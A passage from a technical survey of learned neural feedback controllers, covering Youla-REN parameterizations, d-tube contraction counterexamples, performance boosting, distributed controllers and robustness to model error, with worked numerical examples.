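Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Youla-REN*, found a similar advantage when balancing a pole on a moving cart with a penalty for control inputs above 5. A nonlinear Q trained by gradient descent outperformed a linear one by 11.5%. Because the pole's mass varied, they also had to limit the gain of Q. In another task with the same plant, the Youla-REN came within 0.55% of the optimal cost, while an LSTM used as Q came within 7.72%. An ordinary ReLU recurrent network used as Q produced an unstable controller during training.

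Wang and colleagues compared the Youla-REN with a projection method that trains a recurrent network directly as the controller and solves a semidefinite program after each gradient step. With 140 neurons, the projection method took 36.76 seconds per epoch, and the Youla-REN took 0.18 seconds. The Youla-REN also reached the lowest final cost of all the controllers tested. Every network they tried, including an LSTM, did better when it received the innovation instead of the measurement.

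In *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers*, Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues (2022) also use the network, a REN, as the controller itself. In this role, contraction of the REN alone does not guarantee closed-loop stability, as the opening example shows, so the stability condition has to include the plant.

Wang and colleagues also trained a Youla-REN without gradients, using random search, which perturbs the parameters and compares the resulting costs. Every perturbed controller is still stabilizing, which would matter if the trials ran on real hardware.

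### Nonlinear plants, two difficulties at a time

The cancellation in the estimation error relied on the plant being linear. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, study what remains of the result for

x(t+1) = f(x(t), r(t), u(t)) + d₁(t), y(t) = h(x(t)) + d₂(t),

where r contains known signals, such as a reference to follow. An observer predicts the measurement as h(x̂), and Q receives the innovation ỹ = y − h(x̂) and possibly r.

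Their main assumptions are that the plant with its base controller is contracting and Lipschitz, and that the observer is too. Like an ideal REN observer, the observer must also be correct when nothing disturbs the plant. The plant may be unstable without its base controller.

The problem is hard because it combines nonlinear dynamics, incomplete or noisy measurements, and a requirement for incremental stability, meaning contraction and a Lipschitz bound. When only two of these are present, a suitable Youla parameter Q preserves the required stability.

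A linear plant with incomplete measurements is the case already described. If the plant is nonlinear but a sensor measures the whole state exactly, the controller can predict each state from the previous one. The innovation is then

ỹ(t) = x(t) − f(x(t−1), r(t−1), u(t−1)) = d₁(t−1),

which is simply the last disturbance. The added control again has no effect on it, so the closed loop is contracting and Lipschitz. The converse holds as well.

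For a nonlinear plant with incomplete measurements, the result holds if the closed loop is only required to have a finite gain. The control may now affect the innovation but cannot make it large. The true state follows the observer's equation with an error of at most ‖d₁‖ + γₒ‖d₂‖, where γₒ is the observer's Lipschitz bound. Because the observer contracts, the disturbances and the initial error bound the estimation error for any Q. A finite-gain Q therefore gives a finite-gain loop. The converse also holds if the base controller has a finite gain.

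Earlier theories for nonlinear plants mostly aimed at finite gain or convergence to one equilibrium. For example, Fujimoto and Sugie's *Youla-Kucera Parameterization for Nonlinear Systems via Observer Based Kernel Representations* (2001) generalized the factorizations used for linear plants. According to Wang and colleagues, such theories were hard to use because the parameterizations were difficult to compute and engineers had no flexible family of stable nonlinear systems to use as Q. RENs provide such a family.

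### How contraction can fail

When all three difficulties occur together, disturbances can destroy contraction. Barbara and colleagues give a counterexample with one state,

x(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| + u(t) − r(t) + d(t), y(t) = x(t).

The plant already contracts, so the base controller can be zero. The observer is a copy of the plant without the disturbance, x̂(t+1) = 0.5|x̂(t)| + u(t) − r(t), and the Youla parameter is the static function

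u = min(2.5 − 5ỹ, 0).

All the assumptions hold, but with a constant disturbance d = 2 and r = 0, the loop has two stable long-run responses. Starting from x = 0 and x̂ = −1, the state settles at about −1.44. Starting from x = −1 and x̂ = 0, it settles into a cycle through about −9.33, 6.31 and −0.92.

The cause is visible in the estimation error,

x̃(t+1) = 0.5|x̂(t) + x̃(t)| − 0.5|x̂(t)| + d(t).

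x̂ would cancel for any linear plant, but the absolute values prevent this here. Because the control affects x̂, Q influences its own input.

The loop fails to contract partly because the observer doesn't use the measurement, even though the sensor measures the state exactly. If the observer instead predicted with x̂(t+1) = 0.5|y(t)| + u(t) − r(t), the innovation would equal the last disturbance and the loop would contract. An engineer generally can't do this with incomplete measurements.

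### d-tube contraction

The two responses in the counterexample never converge, but their difference stays bounded. The estimation error satisfies |x̃(t+1)| ≤ 0.5|x̃(t)| + 2, so it is at most 4 in the limit, whatever Q does. In the long run, the two responses differ by at most about 7.9.

Barbara and colleagues turn this observation into a definition. Let χ contain the states of the plant, the controller and the observer. The closed loop is d-tube contracting if any two trajectories with the same known inputs r and the same disturbances d satisfy

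‖χᵃ(t) − χᵇ(t)‖ ≤ κ·αᵗ + γ₁·max‖d‖,

where α < 1, κ depends on the two initial states, and the maximum covers all earlier times. Ordinary contraction would require the last term to be zero. A matching Lipschitz condition adds a term proportional to the sizes of the two disturbance signals, not just to their difference.

The name comes from comparing a disturbed trajectory with an undisturbed one. After their initial differences fade, the disturbed trajectory stays in a tube around the undisturbed one, with a radius proportional to the size of the disturbance. This property is stronger than a finite gain, but the response to an unknown disturbance can still change abruptly within the tube.

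Barbara and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and mild smoothness conditions, every contracting, Lipschitz Q gives a d-tube contracting and d-tube Lipschitz loop. The observer bounds the size of the innovation. The plant, base controller and Q form a contracting system driven by that bounded signal, so the difference between two trajectories is also bounded. Their bound allows the tube to widen as Q becomes more sensitive to the innovation, so a high-gain Q keeps the loop bounded but may leave the tube too wide to be useful.

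If there are no disturbances and only the initial state is unknown, the tube shrinks to nothing. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2023) had already proved in *Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems (Extended Version)* that trajectories converge exponentially in this case. They call the property "contraction with transients" because two trajectories may separate at first, while the observer corrects its initial error. The paper also gives a counterexample in which a constant disturbance and a Q with a gain of 10 destroy contraction.

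Known signals are less of a problem than unknown ones because the observer receives them too. If the estimate starts at the true state and there are no disturbances, the innovation is always zero and the loop's response to the known signal r has a finite Lipschitz bound. Barbara and colleagues therefore recommend estimating disturbances as accurately as possible and passing the estimates to the controller as part of r.

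### Conditions that restore contraction

Full contraction returns if the added control does not affect the innovation or, more precisely, if a contracting, Lipschitz system driven only by r and d generates the innovation. This condition holds when the plant is linear, when its state is measured exactly, or when it has no uncertainty.

If the control does influence the innovation, another option is to limit the gain of Q. By the small-gain argument, the loop contracts when the incremental gain from ũ to ỹ, multiplied by the Lipschitz bound of Q, is below 1. In the counterexample, the plant and the observer each have an incremental gain of at most 2 from the control, so the incremental gain of their difference is at most 4. The loop therefore contracts for any Q with a Lipschitz bound below 1/4, a limit that the example's Q exceeds with its Lipschitz constant of 5. A REN with a prescribed γ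 can satisfy this limit by construction. Frequency weighting, as suggested for the F-16 model, can make the limit less restrictive. The same method covers plants with uncertain parameters.

The limit on a network's gain is usually much looser when its input is an innovation rather than a raw measurement. On the cart-pole, Wang and Manchester could allow a gain of 60 for Q but only about 6 for a network that received the state directly.

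### Which controllers the nonlinear form covers

For nonlinear plants, the converse depends on the observer. Barbara and colleagues show that a controller has a Youla form with a contracting, Lipschitz Q if it also stabilizes the observer and the base controller is contracting and Lipschitz. Stabilizing the observer means that the controller and observer, connected to each other with ỹ as an external input, form a contracting, Lipschitz system.

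This follows automatically for observers of the common form

x̂(t+1) = f(x̂(t), r(t), u(t)) + L(r(t), ỹ(t)),

where L is Lipschitz in both arguments and the base control is a function of x̂, r and y. As in the linear proof, such an observer is just the plant with a particular disturbance and sensor noise. Every controller that makes the real closed loop contracting and Lipschitz therefore has a Youla form.

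The converse is false for nonlinear plants with incomplete measurements, because the Youla form also includes controllers that are only d-tube contracting, such as the one in the counterexample. Training can produce such a controller unless a further constraint on Q excludes it.

### Rewards that do not encourage stability

Reinforcement learning trains a controller to maximize a reward or minimize a cost, which may be unrelated to stability. Wang and Manchester gave an early example on the cart-pole with the cost u², where u is the control input. Applying no control minimizes this cost, but the pole falls over. Their Youla-REN learned to stabilize the system with a small amount of control, although the state could settle slowly at a nonzero equilibrium.

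Barbara and colleagues tested a nonlinear plant with three states, two of which have noisy sensors. The cost was |u| plus 500 times the amount by which |u| exceeded a soft limit, with no term for the state. They note that u = 0 would be optimal if stability didn't matter, but describe the resulting loop as unstable. In the printed equations, the uncontrolled plant returns to the origin from nearby states, but it also has an equilibrium at (1, 0, 1), from which a small push in the wrong direction sends the state towards infinity.

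Over ten random seeds, the Youla-REN had a much lower cost function value than the base controller. The learned control stayed near zero where possible and exceeded the soft limit only slightly and briefly, and the plant remained stable. This shows that training can lower the cost function without losing stability. The Youla-REN was compared only with the base controller, so the results don't show whether it performs better than other learning methods on this task.

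### Training on short runs

An instability can go unnoticed in a short training run. A deviation that grows by 1% per second is only 2.7 times as large after 100 seconds, but about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 seconds.

Barbara and colleagues demonstrated this on an unstable two-state linear plant that John Doyle published in 1978. Its optimal controller can be arbitrarily close to instability, so a very good controller and an unstable one may have almost the same parameters. The training runs lasted 100 seconds. The baseline, called a Residual-REN, also added a REN to the same base controller, but fed it the measurement y instead of the innovation.

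The Youla-RENs converged smoothly to a cost close to the optimum. The Residual-RENs never came close, and their costs fluctuated widely between seeds. With slightly lower learning rates they barely improved on the base controller, and with higher ones their costs fluctuated even more. One Residual-REN was visibly unstable after 687 epochs. After 1,500 and 4,000 epochs, the Residual-RENs had a lower cost than the base controller over the length of a training run, but longer tests showed they were unstable too. The Youla-RENs performed well in long tests at every stage of training.

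This plant is linear, so the stronger theorem applies and no disturbance can destroy contraction. The experiment therefore doesn't test the weaker d-tube guarantee. Both controllers contained a REN, so the experiment does support the choice of the innovation as input.

### Tests on magnets, pendulums and a quadrotor

In 2023, Barbara and colleagues tested learned controllers on two nonlinear plants, a magnetically suspended ball and a pendulum on a motor-driven rotating arm. The Youla-REN performed better than an LSTM added to the same base controller on the first task and slightly worse on the second. The best learned controllers matched nonlinear model predictive control, which plans ahead with a plant model at every step. A smaller Lipschitz bound on the REN worsened performance but could make the control loop harder to disrupt with false measurements. Without a base controller, an LSTM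 or a REN took longer to train and ended up performing worse than the base controllers alone.

The guarantee cannot hold globally for the pendulum. The theorem assumes that the base controller already makes the loop contract. The pendulum is upright at angles of 0°, 360°, 720° and so on, so the controlled system has several equilibria and can contract only within a limited region.

Pries and Ryll (2025), in *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, flew a quadrotor with a REN as the Youla parameter. A conventional controller tracks the desired path, and the REN adds a correction to the commanded acceleration. The REN receives the difference between the measured state and its one-step prediction, along with upcoming points on the path. Pries and Ryll trained it in simulation and transferred it to the aircraft without further tuning. Their proof assumes that the conventional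 controller makes the closed loop contracting and that the model is exact. They note that any model mismatch creates a feedback loop through the REN, which then needs a Lipschitz bound.

### Related results under other assumptions

Several groups developed nonlinear Youla parameterizations at about the same time. Kawano, van der Schaft and Scherpen also use contraction, but Barbara and colleagues point out that the three don't consider how disturbances affect the closed loop, which is where the counterexample arises.

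*Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (2024) treats plants and controllers as maps between whole signals, without reference to an observer's state. According to Barbara and colleagues, its main results cover only finite gain and plants that are already stable, for which a model of the plant can replace the observer. Its results on contraction and Lipschitz bounds assume that disturbances can be measured, so the counterexample, in which the controller doesn't know the disturbance, doesn't apply to them.

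A globally stabilizing base controller is often the hardest thing to obtain. Furieri (2026), in *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback*, needs only a linear controller that works close to the equilibrium. The plant is ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u with its whole state measured, and the controller runs the auxiliary system

dx̂/dt = f(x) − s(x − x̂) + g(x)u,

where ζ̇ = s(ζ) is stable near zero. Subtracting this from the plant equation gives ζ̇ = s(ζ) for ζ = x − x̂, so the control cancels again even though the plant is nonlinear. Every controller with continuously differentiable equations that makes the equilibrium locally exponentially stable can be written as linear feedback of x̂ plus the output of a stable system driven by x and x̂.

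However, the guarantee is only local. All trajectories that start close enough to the equilibrium converge to it, but the theorem doesn't give the size of this region. The model also has no disturbances, so ζ decays on its own. The starting value of x̂ can be learned as a function of the plant's initial state, which gives the learned part a nonzero signal at the start. On a cart-pendulum that had to avoid obstacles, Furieri's controller learned from fewer samples and performed better than ordinary feedforward networks and LSTMs of similar size.

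Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, reverse the usual Youla approach by parameterizing all nonlinear plants that a given controller stabilizes. An engineer can then use data recorded under feedback to identify a plant that may be unstable on its own, and the fitted model is guaranteed to be stable under the controller used to collect the data.

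## Improving a stable system without losing stability (2022 to 2026)

Many plants are already stable, either naturally or because a simple controller stabilizes them, but still behave badly on the way to rest. Two robots that each steer towards a target, for example, may collide before they get there. Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems*, call the task of fixing such behaviour without losing stability "performance boosting". Their plant is

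x(t) = f(x(t−1), u(t−1)) + w(t),

where w is an unknown disturbance, w(0) is the initial state, and sensors measure the whole state. The function f may also depend on time and on earlier states and controls.

Stability here means that if the control and the disturbance both have finite size over infinite time, so does the state. This is weaker than a finite gain, which also requires a fixed bound on the ratio between the sizes. The cost function can be almost any function of the first T steps that has a lower bound and that gradient descent can be applied to, but stability must hold for all time. Model predictive control usually has to restrict the cost function to guarantee stability, whereas this approach does not.

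### The internal-model controller

The controller contains a copy of the plant model. At each step it subtracts the model's prediction from the measured state,

ŵ(t) = x(t) − f(x(t−1), u(t−1)), with ŵ(0) = x(0),

and passes the result to a dynamic system M, which computes the control. In the notation for whole signals, this is u = M(x − F(x, u)), where F applies f at every step.

If the model is exact, ŵ equals w, so the control u = M(w) depends only on the disturbance. A stable M turns a disturbance of finite size into a control of finite size, and the stable plant turns the disturbance and control together into a state of finite size.

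Conversely, any controller that keeps the loop stable defines a stable map from the disturbance w to the control u. Using this map as M gives the same controls for every disturbance. The states also match, because they start at the same w(0) and each later state depends only on earlier states, earlier controls and the disturbance. The stable choices of M therefore give exactly the controllers that keep the loop stable.

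The chemical engineers who developed internal model control in the 1980s knew that a stable M was sufficient for closed-loop stability, even for nonlinear plants. Furieri and colleagues showed that it is also necessary for nonlinear plants with disturbances on the state. Their ŵ equals the innovation in a Youla controller that measures the whole state exactly.

### Reconstructing a disturbance

For the plant

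x(t) = 0.5x(t−1) + u(t−1) + w(t),

the controller computes ŵ(t) = x(t) − 0.5x(t−1) − u(t−1). Suppose M multiplies its input by −0.5, and the disturbance is 4, 0, −1, 0.

| t | w(t) | x(t) | ŵ(t) | u(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 2 + 2 = 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 − 0 − 0 = −1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0 |

The state always equals the latest disturbance, so this M reproduces the feedback law u = −0.5x, which removes each disturbance in one step.

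More generally, u = kx gives the loop x(t) = (0.5 + k)x(t−1) + w(t), and the corresponding M is

u(t) = (0.5 + k)u(t−1) + kw(t).

This M is stable for −1.5 < k < 0.5, which is exactly the range where the loop is stable. The small-gain condition would allow only −0.5 < k < 0.5, because the plant has a gain of 2.

Searching over M is also easier than searching over controllers. The average of two stabilizing feedback laws may fail to stabilize the plant, just as two stable matrices can have an unstable average. Averaging or chaining stable operators always gives another stable operator, so a designer can build M from simple stable parts. Training then simulates the loop for T steps on sampled disturbances and reduces the average loss by gradient descent. If training stops early, the controller may perform poorly, but it still preserves stability.

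### The version based on system level synthesis

Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2022), in *Neural System Level Synthesis*, had reached a similar result by another route. System level synthesis designs the closed loop's responses first and derives the controller from them. The unknowns are two maps, Ψx and Ψu, which turn the disturbance into the state and the control. They must satisfy the plant equation,

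Ψx = F(Ψx, Ψu) + I,

where I passes the disturbance through unchanged, and both maps must be stable. The controller recovers w from the measured state by inverting Ψx and then applies Ψu.

The plant equation determines Ψx once Ψu is known, but a stable Ψu may give an unstable Ψx. For x(t) = 2x(t−1) + u(t−1) + w(t), Ψu = 0 is stable, but the state doubles at every step. An earlier nonlinear method therefore let the plant equation hold only approximately, which can make the resulting controllers overly conservative.

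The 2022 paper satisfies the equation exactly by starting from a base controller K′ and using

u = K′(x) + M(x − F(x, u)).

If the loop with K′ stays stable when a signal of finite size is added to the control, every stable M preserves stability. To reproduce given stable responses, M must equal Ψu − K′(Ψx). This M is stable if K′ is itself a stable system.

A base controller with integral action shows what can go wrong otherwise. In the plant with coefficient 0.5, suppose K′ feeds back −0.1 times the sum of all states so far. This loop is stable. The plant is also stable with no control, but M would have to cancel K′ to achieve that. After a single disturbance of size 1, the states add up to 2, so M would have to output 0.2 forever. No stable M does this, so the parameterization excludes the policy of applying no control.

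### What a finite network leaves out

The theorems allow any stable M, but a computer can search only a family with finitely many parameters. Both papers use a family of RENs. Every REN in this family preserves stability, but the family does not include every suitable controller.

The approximation theorem for RENs covers contracting systems with a Lipschitz bound. According to Furieri and colleagues, it is not known whether RENs can also approximate every operator that is stable in the weaker sense used here. For example, an M that ignores disturbances smaller than 1 and multiplies larger ones by 5 is stable, but its output jumps by 5 at the threshold, and a REN can only replace the jump with a steep ramp. A controller that has to steer around an obstacle on one side or the other may need such a jump.

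A constant bias can make M produce a control forever, even without any disturbance. So the 2024 paper allows trainable biases that vary over the first T steps and are zero afterwards.

Furieri, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *MAD*, point out a more practical weakness. To reproduce even u = kx in the worked example, M needs an internal copy of the closed loop. For a nonlinear plant, training has to discover a nonlinear copy. They propose a control with separate magnitude and direction,

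u(t) = |m(t) + a(t)|·D(t),

where m is the output of a stable M, a is a fading signal computed from the initial state, and D is any function of the states so far with norm at most 1. D can be an ordinary neural network with bounded outputs. Since D never increases the magnitude, the control has finite size whatever D does.

If the plant is stable, the designer can drop m and use this form without a plant model. But then the limit on the control at each time depends only on the initial state, so the controller can barely respond to a large disturbance that arrives after the term a has faded.

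The team trained two simulated robots to cross paths in a narrow corridor, then swapped their starting regions so that the paths no longer crossed. Controllers with the direction term did much better on the new task than one that used only reconstructed disturbances. They performed nearly as well as an ordinary neural controller, which has no stability guarantee. The model-based version also trained faster than the one without a model.

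### Distributed controllers

In a power grid or a group of vehicles, sending every measurement to one computer may be impractical. Suppose the next state of subsystem i depends only on its own state and control and on its neighbours' states. It can then reconstruct its own disturbance as

ŵᵢ(t) = xᵢ(t) − fᵢ(states of i and its neighbours at t−1, uᵢ(t−1)).

If each subsystem feeds only ŵᵢ to its own stable Mᵢ, the combined M is stable and the theorem applies to the whole network. The communication links follow the physical couplings.

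Sharing more information could let a subsystem act before a disturbance reaches it, but local stability then no longer guarantees that the whole system is stable. For example, the rules u₁(t) = ŵ₁(t) + 2u₂(t−1) and u₂(t) = ŵ₂(t) + 2u₁(t−1) are each stable when the other subsystem's control is treated as an outside signal. Together they form a loop in which the controls double at every step. Limiting the gains of the local operators can prevent this. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* also shows how to keep a disturbance in one subsystem from reaching distant ones, provided the controller receives the disturbances one step later.

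### Experiments with simulated robots

In the main test in the 2024 paper, two robots must pass through a gap between obstacles. Each robot is a point mass with nonlinear drag, and a proportional controller pulls it towards its target. With this base controller alone, the robots reach their targets but collide on the way.

The training loss combined distance from the target, control effort, closeness to the other robot and closeness to the obstacles. M was a REN with eight states and eight neurons, trained for 5,000 epochs on 100 random starting positions. After training, the robots passed through the gap without colliding in the test runs shown. When Furieri and colleagues stopped training after 25%, 50% or 75% of the epochs, the paths were worse but the robots still settled at their targets.

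They also trained a REN that read the state directly and had no stability constraint. It had 861 parameters, and the performance-boosting controller had 864. The robots it controlled approached their targets, then drifted away after the end of the training period. Their average sum of squared distances from the target state was 26.60, compared with 20.94 for performance boosting. Because the two controllers differed in both input and stability constraint, the test does not show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

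An online method that computed the smallest control satisfying a collision-avoidance condition scored 25.81. Its robots stopped in front of the gap when they started from symmetric positions. The method minimized control effort rather than distance, so comparing them by distance favours the learned controller.

A freely chosen cost function can encourage safe behavior but does not guarantee it. In one variant, neither robot was supposed to overshoot its target vertically by more than 0.1. The robots broke this rule 67.49% of the time without a penalty and 5.43% of the time with one. The penalty as printed adds the two robots' remaining margins, so one robot's margin can offset the other's violation, which may explain some of the remaining violations. Stability alone does not guarantee that the robots follow this rule or avoid collisions.

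Another task required the robots to visit three waypoints in different orders. A sum of costs per time step can't easily express "visit this point before that one", so the team translated the instructions into a formula of minima and maxima over the whole run. The trained robots visited the waypoints in the right orders. But they always started from the same place and met only slight noise, so the time-varying biases could have stored much of the plan. The result is therefore better evidence that the method can use flexible costs than that the controller can react.

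The 2022 experiments included twelve robots that swapped places without colliding. In a two-robot task, Furieri and colleagues trained the network over 100 time steps and simulated 500. The accumulated cost levelled off with both the untrained and the trained network, as one would expect if the robots came to rest whatever the network's weights.

### Controllers built from L2RU models

M can also be an L2RU, the deep state-space model with a prescribed gain. Zakwan and colleagues instead connect the L2RU directly to the plant's measurements and rely on the small-gain condition. They calculate a gain of 18.573 for a wheeled robot and limit the controller's gain to about 1/18.57. The controller has three layers and receives information from four robots at once. Its cost function has terms for distance to the goals, control effort, obstacles and collisions.

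In simulation, all four robots reached their goals without colliding, and the team saw no appreciable loss of flexibility from the tight gain limit. But the stability guarantee doesn't hold for the robot model as printed. In that model the control input sets the robot's velocity, so a single pulse moves the robot permanently. The pulse is finite, but the change in position it causes is infinite when accumulated over time, so the plant has no finite gain. The calculated gain may refer to a robot with a stabilizing controller that the equations omit.

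The paper compares L2RU controllers with REN-based ones only in words and reports no training times or costs for RENs on the same task. The robot experiment uses the faster, incomplete version of L2RU. Massai and colleagues suggest that the slower, complete version may be better for feedback control, where simulating the plant often limits speed anyway.

Performance boosting would recover part of the speed advantage. In simulated training with an exact model, the whole disturbance sequence w is available in advance, so the program can compute all the controls M(w) with a parallel scan and then simulate the plant. A small-gain controller doesn't allow this, because each control depends on a state that the program has not yet computed.

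### Assumptions compared with the Youla construction

The table compares the methods before a finite network replaces the free operator. "Ordinary" stability means that disturbances of finite size have effects of finite size. "Incremental" stability means contraction and a Lipschitz bound.

| Method | Measurements | Plant | Stability | Controllers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youla, linear plant | partial, noisy | stabilized by a base controller | incremental | all that give incremental stability |
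| Youla, nonlinear plant | partial, noisy | contracting with a base controller | d-tube; incremental in special cases | all that give incremental stability, with common observers |
| Neural system level synthesis | whole state | stabilized by a base controller | ordinary | all, if the base controller is itself stable |
| Performance boosting | whole state | stable or already stabilized | ordinary | all |
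| *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* | partial, noisy | stable | ordinary; incremental if disturbances become known | all |
| L2RU with small gain | state or output | known finite gain | ordinary | only those with low gain |

When a controller has only partial measurements of a nonlinear plant, it can influence its own input, as in the counterexample of Barbara and colleagues. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* avoids this if the controller receives the disturbance on the control one step later, because the controller can then predict the output exactly and isolate the sensor noise.

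Barbara and colleagues argue that learned controllers need incremental stability because they will operate in conditions absent from the training data. Ordinary stability permits the M with a threshold at 1, where disturbances of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to controls of 0 and about 5. Both responses die out, but a small measurement error could determine which one occurs.

Using a REN as M can give guarantees beyond those of the performance-boosting theorem. With an exact model, the control is a Lipschitz function of the disturbance. If the plant is also contracting and Lipschitz, the whole loop is too. The robots in the 2024 gap experiment meet this condition for small time steps. For example, with the printed masses, drag and base controller and a step of 0.05 seconds, the matrix P = [1, 0.25; 0.25, 1], applied to position and velocity along each axis, proves contraction.

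## What the guarantees say about a physical system

The theorems about learned controllers are statements about equations. They apply to a robot or a reactor only if several things are true of the hardware:

- The plant model is accurate, or its error stays within a known bound.
- The base controller stabilizes the real plant throughout its operating region.
- The sensors measure what the theorem assumes, which for performance boosting is the whole state.
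- The actuators can deliver every control that the controller requests.
- The controller samples and responds fast enough.
- The stored, rounded weights still satisfy the matrix inequalities.

A certificate can easily apply to a different loop from the one the physical system runs. *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots* (2026) describes this problem for Koopman models, which replace nonlinear dynamics with linear dynamics of a longer vector of learned features. The usual stability test covers a loop in which the model runs on its own predicted features, but the robot recomputes the features from each measured state, so a different, smaller matrix governs its motion near the target.

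Actuator limits matter most for unstable plants. If x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) and |u| cannot exceed 1, no controller can bring back a state above 5. For a stable plant, clipping the output of a stable M gives another stable operator, so the guarantee still holds as long as the controller's internal model receives the clipped value.

Slow sampling can also destabilize a loop. The state of the plant ẋ = x + u decays at rate 2 under the continuous control u = −3x. If the controller updates u only every h seconds, each interval multiplies the state by 3 − 2eʰ, so the loop is stable only for h below about 0.69.

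The controller also has to stay the same while it runs. Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, point out that switching between stabilizing controllers can destabilize a loop. For example, alternating between the stable matrices [0.5, 2; 0, 0] and [0, 0; 2, 0.5] can make the state grow fourfold every two steps. Their method allows updates on a schedule or when the state meets a trigger condition, provided the controllers' gains stay within certain limits.

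### A wrong coefficient

Suppose a performance-boosting controller assumes the plant

x(t) = 0.5x(t−1) + u(t−1) + w(t),

but the true coefficient is 0.6. Let M multiply its input by a constant m. With an exact model, every m gives a stable loop. With the wrong coefficient, the controller reconstructs

ŵ(t) = 0.1x(t−1) + w(t),

so the control now affects its own input through the state. Substituting u = mŵ into the true plant gives

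x(t) = 0.6x(t−1) + 0.1m·x(t−2) + w(t) + m·w(t−1).

This loop is stable exactly when −10 < m < 4. The small-gain test gives |m| < 4, because the gain from u to x is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 and the model error multiplies x by 0.1. The test ignores the sign of m, so it misses the stable values between −10 and −4.

The error has little effect when m is modest. With m = −0.5, it leaves a tenth of a disturbance after one step and a hundredth after two, where otherwise none would remain.

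### The robustness theorems

Furieri and colleagues prove a general version in their 2024 paper. Let Δ(x, u) be the difference between the real plant and the model, with gain γ_Δ, and let γ_P be the gain of the real plant from the control and disturbance to the state. The loop is stable if the gain of M satisfies

γ_M < 1/(γ_Δ(γ_P + 1)).

The proof starts from ŵ = Δ(x, u) + w. Bounding x by the plant's gain gives

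‖ŵ‖ ≤ γ_Δ(γ_P + 1)‖u‖ + (γ_Δγ_P + 1)‖w‖.

Since ‖u‖ ≤ γ_M‖ŵ‖, the condition keeps the total gain around the loop below 1. This bounds ŵ, then u, then x. In the example, the limit is 1/(0.1·3.5), or about 2.86, which is stricter than 4 because the theorem also allows for errors that depend on the control.

The limit on M disappears as the model error goes to zero, but a small-gain limit on the whole feedback law would remain. Furieri and colleagues do not determine how much the best achievable performance worsens with model error.

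The Youla-REN results use the small-gain limit already described for a Youla parameter, but the limit must hold for every possible value of the uncertain parameters. Wang and Manchester apply this limit to linear plants. They exempt the REN's response to a reference signal from it, so that response can have any finite gain, because the reference does not depend on the control.

Barbara and colleagues extend the test to nonlinear plants with partial measurements and allow a different gain limit at each frequency. The plant, base controller and observer together must already be contracting for every plant the uncertainty allows.

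### An uncertain pole mass

Barbara and colleagues tested this on a simulated, linearized cart-pole whose pole mass could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kg. The base controller was designed for a pole mass of 0.2 kg. With a filter in front of the REN, the limit on its gain was about 0.04 for slow innovations and rose towards 3,400 for very fast ones. Without the filter, the limit was 120 at all frequencies.

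The Youla-REN was stable across the whole range of masses, and its cost was close to that of a linear controller designed with knowledge of the true mass. An LSTM added to the same base controller performed well for most masses but became unstable for light poles. During the training period its motion looked almost the same as the Youla-REN's, and it diverged only later.

Removing the filter or replacing the REN with a linear system raised the cost, but feeding the REN the measurement instead of the innovation raised it most. The filter settings imply that this last change lowered the REN's allowed gain by a factor of about 230 at every frequency, because the control affects the measurement much more than it affects the innovation.

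In Wang and Manchester's earlier cart-pole test, the LSTM's cost was 16.14% above optimal outside the training conditions, more than double its gap within them, while the Youla-REN stayed close to optimal. Both studies used linear plants with a known range for a single parameter, which is a mild form of model error.

### Where a mismatch bound comes from

The easiest way to get a bound is from a known parameter range, which a program can search for the worst gain. Getting a bound from data requires further assumptions. Suppose the example controller reconstructs ŵ = 0.2 when the previous state was 2, and the real disturbance never exceeds 0.05. If the plant is linear, the error δ in the coefficient lies between 0.075 and 0.125. The small-gain limit on |m| is (0.5 − δ)/δ, which equals 3 at the largest possible error, so this single measurement is enough to certify every |m| below 3.

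For a nonlinear plant, one measurement gives no information about distant states. If the mismatch between the model and the plant has Lipschitz constant L, and every point in a region lies within a distance h of a sample, then the mismatch anywhere in the region is at most Lh above its largest value at the samples. Covering a six-dimensional unit cube with samples 0.1 apart in each direction takes about a million samples. L also depends on the real plant, and finite data can only give a lower bound on it.

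*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) also describes how guarantees for learned models depend on assumptions. Linear regression supports bounds on the coefficients if the chosen form of the model is right. Neural networks support deterministic error bounds if the designer assumes some regularity, such as a Lipschitz constant. Gaussian processes, which estimate a probability distribution over functions, give probabilistic bounds that depend on the assumed prior and noise.

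Sampling usually gives a constant error limit ε, and a constant limit does not imply a finite gain, because the error may not vanish as the state approaches zero. It still supports a weaker conclusion. In the example, suppose the mismatch is at most ε while |x| ≤ R, the disturbance and initial state are at most d, and the output of M never exceeds μ times its largest input so far. Then |ŵ| ≤ ε + d. The real state equals the model's response to u and ŵ, so

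|x| ≤ 2(1 + μ)(ε + d).

If the right-hand side is at most R, the state never leaves the region where the error limit holds. With R = 5, ε = 0.5 and d = 0.1, μ can be at most about 3.2. The state stays bounded but may not settle at zero.

The magnitude-and-direction controllers of Furieri and colleagues don't need an accurate model to preserve stability, but they become less flexible as model uncertainty grows.

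### Stable but unsafe

*Physical AI* (2026) notes that a stable robot's path to its goal may pass through an obstacle. Contraction with K = 3 allows a robot that starts one metre from its target to move up to three metres from it before converging.

A gain bound can also be too large to help. With the wrong coefficient, m = 3.9 passes the small-gain test, but a constant disturbance of 0.01 eventually moves the state to 4.9. Without control, the same disturbance would move the state to only 0.025.

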